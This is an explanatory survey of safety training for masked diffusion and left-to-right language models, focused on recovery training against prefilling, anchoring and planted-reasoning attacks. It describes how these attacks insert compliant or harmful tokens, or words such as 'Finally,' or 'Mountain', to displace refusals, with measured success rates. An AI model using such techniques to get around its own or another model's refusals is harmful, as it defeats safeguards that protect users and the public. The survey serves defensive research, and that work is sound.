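# Training language models to recover a safe response after harmful text appears mid-generation

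## How masked diffusion models write and refuse

A masked diffusion language model starts with a response made only of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. Most chatbots instead write one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, from left to right. Developers train both kinds of model to refuse harmful requests. But if a few words of a compliant answer appear among the blanks early on, a masked diffusion model often completes the harmful answer, even though it would have refused the same request if it had started with only blanks. Recovery training is fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) that starts from these partly written harmful answers and teaches the model to finish with a safe response.

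### From blanks to text

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLaDA, a model that much of the safety research uses. LLaDA is built around a single neural network called the mask predictor, which takes the prompt and a partly blank response. For every blank at once, it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The words to the right of a blank count as much as the words to the left.

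Yamabe and Sakuma (2026), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, give a convenient notation for what happens next. Call the query $q$. The response has $L$ token positions, a number the user sets in advance, and the process takes $T$ steps. The intermediate state $r_t$ is the response as it stands after step $t$, so $r_0$ is all blanks and $r_T$ is finished text. (Nie and colleagues run the clock the other way, from 1 for all blank down to 0.) Each step $t$ has two parts:

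1. The mask predictor $\pi_\theta$ takes $q$ and $r_{t-1}$ and proposes a token for every blank, which gives a complete draft $\tilde r_t$.
2. The masking strategy $m_t$ keeps some of the new tokens and turns the others back into blanks, which gives $r_t$.

In this example, the query is "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", the response has six positions to fill in three steps, and each word counts as one token for simplicity. The last position will hold the end-of-sequence token, written here as "(end)", which marks where a response stops.

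| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_0$ | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ | ___ |
| Draft at step 1 | Mercury | is | is | the | planet | (end) |
| $r_1$ | Mercury | ___ | ___ | ___ | planet | ___ |
| Draft at step 2 | Mercury | is | the | closest | planet | (end) |
| $r_2$ | Mercury | is | ___ | ___ | planet | (end) |
| Draft at step 3, and $r_3$ | Mercury | is | the | closest | planet | (end) |

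The first draft is poor: it repeats "is" because the predictor fills all six blanks using only the query, and its guess for one blank cannot depend on its guess for a neighboring one. The masking strategy happens to keep "Mercury" and "planet". With those two words in place, the second draft is correct, and the third step only has to fill the remaining blanks.

The basic masking strategy chooses at random which positions stay blank. A position that is blank before step $t$ stays blank with probability $(T-t)/(T-t+1)$, so on average $(T-t)/T$ of all positions are still blank after step $t$. With six positions and three steps, an average of four are blank after the first step, two after the second and none after the third. Yamabe and Sakuma mostly use $L = T = 128$, which gives an average of one new token per step, so at "step 4" in their experiments roughly four tokens have been filled in.

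A token that the masking strategy keeps is called committed. In standard decoding (the procedure that turns predictions into text), it stays fixed until the end. Most models in the safety experiments work this way, though some newer ones can revise committed tokens. Suppose step 1 had kept "Venus" in the first position. At step 2 the predictor might well put most of its probability on "Mercury" there, but a prediction for a filled position has no effect. The model would then fill the remaining blanks to fit "Venus", and the likely result is a fluent wrong answer. *Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) describes a related problem with filling several blanks at once. Tokens filled in the same step can clash, as the two copies of "is" would have done, and once committed they become context for every later prediction.

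Left-to-right models, which the literature calls autoregressive, commit tokens too. They assign a response the probability

$$p(r \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(r^i \mid q, r^1, \dots, r^{i-1}),$$

so each token depends on the query and on the tokens before it, and on nothing after it. When such a model goes wrong, it goes wrong at the next word. A masked diffusion model can go wrong at position 90 of a response that is otherwise blank, and that one word then bears on the positions on both sides of it.

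Part of what developers get in return is speed. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems, Yao measured about 0.26 passes through the network per generated token for LLaDA2.1-mini, a newer model in the LLaDA family. A left-to-right model needs one pass per token. However, each pass through the original LLaDA takes more computation, because it cannot use the caching that lets left-to-right models avoid repeating earlier work. The two-way context also helps with tasks that run backwards. Nie and colleagues gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the line before or after it. GPT-4o scored 82.7% on the next line and 34.3% on the previous one. LLaDA was much weaker on the next line, at 48.8%, but dropped only to 42.4% on the previous one.

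### Which blanks to fill first

The masking strategy need not be random. A common alternative keeps the most probable predictions and masks the least probable ones again. Another splits the response into blocks and completes them one at a time from left to right; with blocks of a single token, this is ordinary left-to-right writing. Nie and colleagues compared these strategies on GSM8K, with 512 positions, 256 steps and blocks of 32. They tested both the base model, trained only to predict text, and the Instruct model, fine-tuned to follow instructions.

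| Filling order | Base model, % correct | Instruct model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| Most confident first | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Most confident first, within left-to-right blocks | 64.4 | 73.8 |

The collapse to 12.9% comes from how the model was fine-tuned. Nie and colleagues padded short responses with end-of-sequence tokens and trained the model to predict the padding like any other token. The Instruct model therefore gives end-of-sequence tokens very high probability, and a rule that keeps the most confident predictions first scatters them through the response before the model has written an answer. Blocks limit the damage because the rule can only choose among the next 32 positions. *MMaDA* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a model derived from LLaDA. When asked for a detailed description of an oil painting, that model produced one sentence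 without blocks and a long paragraph with them.

Dream, a model from a different research group, can also rank blanks by entropy, first filling the positions where the predictor concentrates its probability on the fewest candidates. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that users can adjust the filling order anywhere from nearly left-to-right to fully random.

This freedom matters for safety because whoever runs the model picks the order at run time. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue in *A2D*, a paper on defending these models, that harmful words can therefore appear at any position and any step, and that safety training which assumes a fixed order suits these models poorly. This seems right, at least for open models, whose users control the decoding procedure. A company that serves a model only through its own interface could fix the order itself.

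### Learning to fill blanks

Training runs the process backwards. The developer takes finished text, blanks out part of it, and scores the predictor on how much probability it gives to the missing tokens. For fine-tuning on pairs of a query $q$ and a response $r$, the query stays intact. The training program draws a mask rate $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1 and blanks each token of the response independently with probability $\lambda$, which gives a damaged response $r_\lambda$. The loss is

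$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[r_\lambda^i \text{ is blank}]\,\log \pi_\theta(r^i \mid q, r_\lambda)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 at blank positions and 0 elsewhere, so only blanks contribute to the loss. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, three of six tokens are blank, and the predictor gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, which sum to 2.41, and dividing by $\lambda$ doubles that to 4.82. The token with probability 0.2 contributes most of the loss, and the training update raises its probability most. The factor $1/\lambda$ compensates for lightly blanked text having fewer terms. It also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the text's probability. Pre-training, the first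 and longest stage, uses the same loss on ordinary text with no separate query.

A mask rate near 1 resembles the first steps of generation and a rate near 0 the last ones, so one network learns to handle all of them. Nie and colleagues explain that the network does not need the time step as an input, because the right prediction for a blank depends only on the visible tokens. The network also receives no record of where those tokens came from, so it cannot distinguish a word that an outsider planted in the response from the same word generated by the model two steps earlier.

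The exact probability of a whole response is hard to compute in a masked diffusion model. A left-to-right model computes it by multiplying one probability per token, but a masked diffusion model can produce the same text through an enormous number of filling paths. Researchers therefore estimate a bound on the probability by averaging the loss over many random maskings. Methods that need the probability of whole responses, including much of reinforcement learning, must rely on these noisy estimates.

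### Why refusal training starts from a blank response

A model fresh from pre-training will continue harmful text as readily as any other. Refusal training changes that. In its simplest form, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and fine-tune on the pairs with the loss above. Other versions show the model a better and a worse response to the same request, or let it generate responses and reinforce the ones that a reward model (a second network that scores responses) rates as safe. The usual starting point is the all-blank response, for the plain reason that every response to an ordinary user starts there. Yamabe and Sakuma write the standard aim as

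$$\min_\theta \; p(r_T = r \mid q, r_0),$$

where $r$ is now a harmful response: make it improbable that the process ends in $r$ when it begins from blanks. Their objection is that this puts no constraint on $p(r_T = r \mid q, r_t)$ for a state $r_t$ that already holds some of the words of $r$. The first probability can fall to almost nothing while the second stays high.

That description fits reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning. Because $\lambda$ varies, the supervised loss does use partly filled responses, but their visible words come from the refusal. The network learns to complete "I ___ help ___ that", and never trains on a response whose visible words have already begun to comply. Reinforcement learning from an all-blank start has a similar problem, because a model that mostly refuses fills its own early states with refusal words and rarely reaches a compliant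 one. Both methods leave out the states in which a few early tokens can override the refusal.

### The models in the experiments

Four open models, all from 2025, carry most of the evidence.

LLaDA 8B Instruct has eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Nie and colleagues pre-trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on 4.5 million prompt–response pairs, without reinforcement learning.

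LLaDA 1.5 is that model after further training on 350,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced the noise in the probabilities by averaging over eight random maskings. They also used the same maskings for the model and the frozen copy they compared it with, so that much of the noise cancels. The model gained 4.7 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

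Ye and colleagues built Dream 7B by retraining Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model, to fill in blanks. The retraining used 580 billion tokens, about a quarter of what was used to train LLaDA. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.8 million instruction pairs. Like Qwen2.5, Dream uses the network's internal state at one position to predict the token at the next.

MMaDA 8B handles images as well as text. Yang and colleagues started from LLaDA 8B Instruct and trained it further on web text, captioned images, general instructions and reasoning problems. They don't mention a safety dataset in their description of the training data.

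Yamabe and Sakuma gave three of these models the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, a standard test set, without any attack. GPT-4o judged 2.0% of LLaDA's responses harmful, 1.0% of LLaDA 1.5's and 79.7% of MMaDA's. Since MMaDA began as LLaDA, the later training presumably removed most of the refusals. Recovery training therefore has to build a habit of refusing in MMaDA, while in the two LLaDA models it extends an existing one.

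Those low figures for LLaDA can vary between tests. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, plain harmful requests succeeded 14.6% of the time against LLaDA, 12.7% against LLaDA 1.5 and 0.2% against Dream. Jeung and colleagues note that the safety training of these three models is not public, so it is hard to tell why Dream refuses much more reliably.

*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Chinese company Ant Group, later scaled diffusion language models up to 100 billion parameters. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, which had the best average score among the comparable diffusion models in its tests. Commercial systems include Mercury from Inception Labs and Gemini Diffusion from Google DeepMind. As of June 2026, left-to-right models still dominated. The 2025 diffusion models sometimes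 trailed them by a wide margin. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Ye and colleagues list 39.2% for the instruction-tuned Dream and 75.5% for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 of the same size, which had also had reinforcement learning. Diffusion models do better on some puzzles with many interlocking constraints. The base version of Dream solved 81% of small Sudoku grids, compared with 21% for the base version of Qwen2.5.

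## Recovery training in models that write left to right

The idea of recovery training came from a finding about left-to-right chat models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the response. Once a reply gets past those tokens without a refusal, the chat model often continues much as the base model would.

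The simplest way past a model's refusals is prefilling, which means fixing the opening words of a response before the model starts to write. It is an ordinary developer feature, and Anthropic's documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends it for skipping preambles and enforcing formats such as JSON. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* gives the example of asking who won the 2022 World Cup and fixing "Argentina" as the start of the reply. The same feature lets an attacker start the reply to a harmful request with words of agreement. Some companies have removed it. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling. But anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can still prefill any text.

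### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Qi and colleagues located the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Take a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $h$. At position $k$, the aligned model (the one with safety training) and the base model both see the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token $v$. The divergence at that position is

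$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}.$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that continues the harmful answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.20, the divergence is about 1.54. If ten tokens later the probabilities are 0.11 and 0.10, the divergence is about 0.0005, so safety training has barely changed the model's prediction at that point.

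The test used the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, with answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

Safety training can pass ordinary safety tests just by making the first words of a refusal likely, because a base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

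Qi and colleagues say this happens because, as with diffusion models, hardly any training responses begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients, which determine how training adjusts the network. After the first words of a refusal, the base model predicts the rest with confidence, which leaves little error to correct. They prove that if every later token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient from those tokens shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5, so the proof describes an idealized version of the effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes another asymmetry, which arises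 because an early token influences every later prediction. It therefore receives gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token receives it mostly from its own term.

### A harmful opening followed by a refusal

In the extreme case, a model could give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 but, if that token appeared anyway, give the rest of the answer a probability of 1. Inserting that one token would then make the model write the rest of the answer.

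Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train on that situation. They collected 256 triples of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term raises the probability of the refusal given the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model does not learn to produce them. Half of the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses the original model's answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$ to preserve the rest of the model's behavior. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2. The resulting training texts read oddly because the refusal begins in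 the middle of a harmful sentence.

The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful response. GPT-4 judged the responses, and only those it gave its highest harmfulness score counted as harmful.

| Prefilled harmful tokens | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, % | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| After recovery training, % | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

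The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as intended. Protection against attacks through the prompt was weaker. The success rate of GCG, an attack that optimizes a string of characters to append to the request, fell only from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) later prefilled harmful answers up to thousands of tokens long to test how far into a response the training still works. After 500 prefilled tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time, while a version with Qi and colleagues' training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues conclude that the training only moves the point of failure further into the response. That seems a little harsh, since 500 tokens is well beyond the 100 that Qi and colleagues trained on, but the protection clearly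 fades.

Recovery training can also be easy to undo. Fifty steps of further fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the Gemma model's refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues found that their Llama 2 model lost less safety than the original during harmless fine-tuning, so durability may depend on the model or the test.

### A token for starting over

Qi and colleagues' training leaves the harmful opening in a reply that goes wrong. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, taught models to retract this opening by generating a reset token, which they added to the vocabulary. The serving software discards everything before the token and sends the user only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context.

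Training began with supervised fine-tuning. The model saw a request and a partial harmful answer, cut off at a point where a safety classifier already flagged it, and learned to produce the reset token and then a safe answer. The second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response. In some pairs, the better response opened harmfully, reset and ended safely, while the worse one was the complete harmful answer. In others, meant to discourage needless resets, the better response was an uninterrupted safe answer, while the worse one reset partway and turned harmful.

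Llama 3 8B learned to reset mainly during preference training. It reset on 0.2% of harmful test requests after supervised fine-tuning and on 49.9% after DPO. Compared with training on the same data without resets, training with them cut unsafe responses to plain harmful requests from 5.2% to 1.5% and the success rate of prefilling from 85.0% to 2.6%. AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt in the style of handmade jailbreaks, still succeeded 37.0% of the time, and an attack designed to suppress the reset token succeeded 21.0% of the time.

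These tests assume that the attacker cannot directly change the reset token's probability, but someone who runs the model can. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues applied a strong penalty to the token to study how resetting affects speed, the rate of unsafe responses doubled.

*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) objects that a full reset is also wasteful when one bad phrase turns up after pages of good text. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) replaced the reset with a command to delete the last $x$ tokens. They built training examples by inserting a harmful passage into a safe answer at a random but plausible place, so they knew exactly how much to delete and how the text should continue. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a safe response or a successful correction, −1 for an uncorrected violation and −0.5 for an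 unnecessary deletion.

They then tested the models with harmful text placed after a harmless beginning. This attack succeeded 68–81% of the time against ordinary instruction-tuned models and 3–7% of the time against theirs. Plain harmful requests succeeded against their models about 1% of the time, but this rose to 7% when they blocked deletions in the middle of the response. So some of the benefit comes from corrections well after the opening.

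### Checking again partway through

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues triggered refusals in the middle of a reply without changing the model's weights. They reinserted the few marker tokens that always separate the user's message from the reply in a chat model. Refusal training repeatedly pairs these tokens with the start of a refusal, so inserting them mid-reply can trigger a refusal there too.

In one version of the method, the software pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the conversation. It adds the markers to the copy and lets the model generate up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user gets the refusal and the reply ends. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the reply continues. A faster version doesn't generate these extra tokens. Instead, it applies a linear classifier to the network's internal state at the inserted marker and stops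 the reply if the classifier detects harm.

With 500 harmful tokens prefilled, the first version raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rates to between 79% and 94%, and the classifier stopped at least 99.7% of the replies. Without the method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. With it, the model refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. Inserting the markers worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model, but the classifier still detected almost everything. The network seems to contain the information that a reply is harmful while the model is still writing it, which suggests that recovery training doesn't have to teach the model from scratch what counts as harmful. The method needs an operator to run the checks, though, and a user who controls an open model can leave them out.

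### Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives attackers another place to plant text. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and made the others continue from it. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, answered 72.2% of harmful requests safely on its own and 35.1% after the planted reasoning.

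Their training method, RECAP, uses such reasoning as a starting point for reinforcement learning. For half of the harmful requests, the chain of thought begins with unsafe reasoning from a weaker model. Some harmless requests begin with overcautious reasoning instead, to limit over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The model continues from there several times, and a reward $R_i$ scores only the final answer of each attempt $i$. Each attempt then gets an advantage

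$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and the update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of four attempts recover and earn a reward of 1 while the other two earn 0, the advantages are +1 and −1. The update covers only the tokens after the planted reasoning, so the model gets neither credit nor blame for words it did not write. If every attempt earns 0, there is nothing to compare and the program drops the request. The model therefore has to recover by chance now and then before it can learn to do so reliably.

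Peng and colleagues planted flawed reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter model's output, using a different source of reasoning than in training. The original model gave safe answers 45.1% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests raised this to 79.2%, and RECAP raised it to 98.7%. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests with nothing planted in the reasoning, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 72.9% and RECAP 88.8%. Planting the flawed reasoning three times in a row, each time telling the model to start over, lowered RECAP's score only to 97.4%.

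Safety was worse when every harmful request came with planted reasoning than when only some did, apparently because the model no longer learned to begin safely on its own. Planted passages of 100 to 500 words helped, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined. Planting safe reasoning was worse than planting none, since the model could get the reward by following it.

### Prefilling in 2026

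Prefilling still works on many current models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that it reliably produced harmful responses across a wide range of recent open models. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) used prefilling as a harder test because safety-trained models already scored close to the maximum on the standard tests. It again found that ordinary supervised refusal training was shallow.

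General improvements in safety do not reliably protect models against prefilling attacks. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), designed to stop attacks made through the prompt, cut the average success rate of prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, but the rate for Llama 3 8B stayed above 83%. The paper concludes that some models may still need training on prefilled responses. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that adding harmful openings to the training data made models more robust under every training method it tested, but helped DPO less than methods based on supervised fine-tuning.

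Researchers also still use token-by-token measurements to check how far into a response safety training has an effect. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100, and its models resisted prefilling better. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a training method for reasoning models, kept the KL divergence high throughout responses to harmful requests and low on general ones.

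### From openings to scattered tokens

Even in left-to-right models, training a model to recover from harmful openings only partly teaches it to recover from harmful text later in a reply. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and having Llama 2 7B Chat continue from there. They compared fine-tuning on plain refusals, on recovery from harmful openings, as Qi and colleagues had done, and on recovery from harmful passages inside refusals. For the last method, they tried 32 insertion points per refusal and trained on the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful answer.

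| Fine-tuning | Opening, 25 tokens | Opening, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Harmful openings | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Harmful passages inside refusals | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The figures are attack success rates in percent. Training on openings lowered the rate in both tests, but when 25 harmful tokens appeared inside a refusal, the rate was still almost seven times as high as after training on the matching case.

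The gap could well be larger in a masked diffusion model. A prefilled opening is one unbroken block at the start, and only its length varies. A contaminated state is an intermediate state that already holds compliant or harmful tokens answering a harmful request, and these tokens can be anywhere in the response, with blanks on both sides. In a response of 128 positions, four tokens can occupy any of about 10.7 million sets of positions, while four prefilled tokens can occupy only one. Training examples can therefore cover only a small sample of these sets.

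A left-to-right model can recover by breaking off and adding a refusal after the harmful words, whereas a diffusion model with a fixed number of positions has to build a safe response around them. In the earlier example about the planet closest to the Sun, if "Venus" is stuck in the first of six positions, the model can still write "Venus is not the closest". Each additional committed word leaves less room for this kind of repair. But if there are blanks to the left of the harmful words, a diffusion model can put a refusal in front of them, which a left-to-right model cannot do.

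Backtracking and repeated checks depend on the text having a clear order. When a model emits a reset token, the software discards everything before it, but in a diffusion model's half-filled response the harmful tokens may lie on either side. Reinserting the reply markers is awkward for a similar reason, although a classifier could presumably still read the network's internal state between denoising steps.

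Qi and colleagues and RECAP both start from a state that the model would rarely reach by itself, mix in ordinary starts, and train only on what comes next. This basic recipe carries over more easily to diffusion models, where the starting state $h_{\le k}$ becomes a partly filled response $r_t$. The reinforcement learning version is harder to adapt because its updates need the probabilities of the model's own responses, which are noisy estimates for a diffusion model.

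## Why a few early tokens can override a refusal

Yamabe and Sakuma gave the name "priming vulnerability" to the failure that recovery training addresses: once a few compliant or harmful tokens are in the intermediate state, the remaining steps tend to produce a harmful response. They measured it with an anchoring test, which places part of a harmful response in the intermediate state at a chosen step and lets the model finish. (Their own name for it is the anchoring attack.)

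### The anchoring test

The test assumes someone can intervene in the denoising process. Yamabe and Sakuma pair a harmful request with a harmful response $r$ taken from a model without safety training. At the intervention step, they replace the model's whole draft with $r$. The masking strategy then turns most positions back into blanks, as it normally would at that step, and the model fills them in on its own. With 128 positions and 128 steps, intervening at step 1 leaves about one harmful token, and intervening at step 32 leaves about 32, a quarter of the response.

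The masking strategy randomly chooses which tokens to keep, so the one token left at step 1 may be a neutral word like "the". All the visible tokens come from the harmful response, so the model also loses any refusal words it had already committed. In that respect, the test is harder than one where a stray harmful word appears among the model's own tokens.

The table gives the attack success rate in percent on the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors, with GPT-4o as the judge. None of these models had recovery training.

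| Intervention step | None | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct | 2.0 | 17.3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 88.7 | 96.7 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 35.0 | 62.0 | 87.3 | 96.7 |
| MMaDA | 79.7 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 |

These figures are averages over three runs. Yamabe and Sakuma give 21% for LLaDA Instruct at step 1 in their text. The standard deviation for that entry is 4.6 points, so the 21% may well come from a single run. The MMaDA results are of little use here because the model rarely refuses in the first place.

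The curve has a similar shape with other judges and another set of requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rated 15.0% of LLaDA Instruct's responses harmful at step 1 and 92.0% at step 32. Counting every response without a refusal phrase as harmful gave 19.0% and 72.7%. On 50 requests from AdvBench, an older and more direct set, GPT-4o rated 8% and 98% of responses harmful.

Intervening later leaves more harmful tokens and fewer steps to recover. The test changes both at once, so one cannot tell from the curve how much each contributes.

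### Which words displace a refusal

Yamabe and Sakuma used a simple probe to test whether the network treats a word like "Sure" as a decision to comply, or whether dangerous words make dangerous text more likely. They took one harmful request, put a single word or short phrase in the middle of an otherwise blank response, and added up the probability that LLaDA Instruct gave to nine stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot".

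Of the 30 insertions tested, "Finally,", "Next," and "Then," lowered the refusal probability most. "Mountain" came fourth, ahead of "Sure," and "Yes,". Words for weapons and poisons did not lower it consistently, although they fit the request best.

Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that a word is more likely to override a refusal if it rarely occurs in refusals. A refusal often names the thing it refuses to help with, so a word like "weapon" can easily appear in one. Few refusals contain "Finally," halfway through, and hardly any contain the word "mountains".

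One word can greatly reduce the chance of a refusal. Suppose a model would refuse a request 98% of the time, which is odds of 49 to 1. A word that is 100 times as common in compliant answers as in refusals cuts those odds to 0.49 to 1, or a 33% chance of a refusal. A word that is equally common in both doesn't change the odds. Several weaker clues can also have a large combined effect. If four words are each four times as common in compliant answers, and each counts as separate evidence, together they cut the odds by a factor of 256. A network trained to fill in blanks from context learns to make roughly this inference.

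On this account, the model produces text that fits the words already written, and a refusal no longer fits. It can comply without "deciding" to. Training a model to refuse after a list of agreeable words would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

The probe covers only one request, one model and one position. A lower refusal probability also need not lead to a harmful answer, since "mountain" might produce something odd instead. A broader check used the JBB-Behaviors requests and the anchoring test. Intervening at step 4 pushed the probability of the refusal phrases close to zero, but only 44.0% of LLaDA Instruct's final responses were harmful, so the model often gave a harmless response even when those phrases had become improbable.

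### The argument from the starting point

Yamabe and Sakuma attribute the vulnerability to safety training that starts from an all-blank response, which doesn't constrain what the model does from contaminated states. They add that a harmful response $r$ is more probable from a contaminated state $r_t$ than from the blank state $r_0$: $p(r_T = r \mid q, r_t) > p(r_T = r \mid q, r_0)$. They conclude that a model that is safe from a blank start may still be unsafe from a contaminated state, and that it has to train on contaminated states to become safe in them.

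Splitting the probability at step $t$ makes the logic clearer. The sum below runs over every state $s$ that the process could be in at that step:

$$p(r_T = r \mid q, r_0) = \sum_s p(r_t = s \mid q, r_0)\; p(r_T = r \mid q, r_t = s).$$

Suppose a model can reach the harmful answer $r$ through only one contaminated state. It enters that state with probability 0.5 and then completes $r$ with probability 0.9, so the overall probability of $r$ is 0.45. If safety training cuts the chance of entering the state to 0.01, the overall probability drops to 0.009 and the model looks safe, but it still completes $r$ with probability 0.9 once it is in that state. An anchoring test in effect sets the probability of entering the state to 1, which raises the overall probability to 0.9.

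Yamabe and Sakuma found direct support for the inequality. They gave three models the opening tokens of harmful responses and measured how much probability the models assigned to the rest. In all three, the probability per token was higher than from a blank start, and the gap tended to grow as more of the response was supplied. However, the same would presumably be true of harmless text, since nearly any text is easier to predict when part of it is visible. The inequality therefore holds almost automatically and reveals little about safety training in particular.

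The argument is weaker where it moves from "no guarantee" to "no protection". One network handles every state, so training from blank responses could also make it safer in contaminated ones. One can test this by training two copies of a model with the same requests, rewards and algorithm, starting one from blank responses and the other from contaminated states. If the argument is right, the first copy should still do badly on the anchoring test. Yamabe and Sakuma trained a control like the first copy, and it remained far more vulnerable than the model trained on contaminated states.

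### How soon the outcome is settled

If safety training mostly shapes the first steps, a safety-trained model should differ from its base model there and resemble it later. Jeung and colleagues tested this by adapting the divergence measurement that Qi and colleagues used on left-to-right models. They had the base version of LLaDA write harmful responses to 150 requests from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. They revealed each response one token at a time and compared the two models' predictions for the next position to be filled.

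For both LLaDA Instruct and LLaDA 1.5, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly, whether the models revealed tokens from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. The random order is the most informative because its early steps are spread across the response. In that case, the effect of safety training seems to weaken as more harmful tokens become visible, wherever they are.

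Early tokens matter most in experiments that fix a word and let the model continue. In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that a compliant opening on plain harmful requests raised LLaDA Instruct's attack success rate by 76.9% (apparently percentage points), while fixing the first word as "Sorry" on disguised requests lowered it by 24.3%. They also forced "Sorry" into the first position at steps ranging from 1 to 32 of a 64-step process, and it helped more the earlier they did so.

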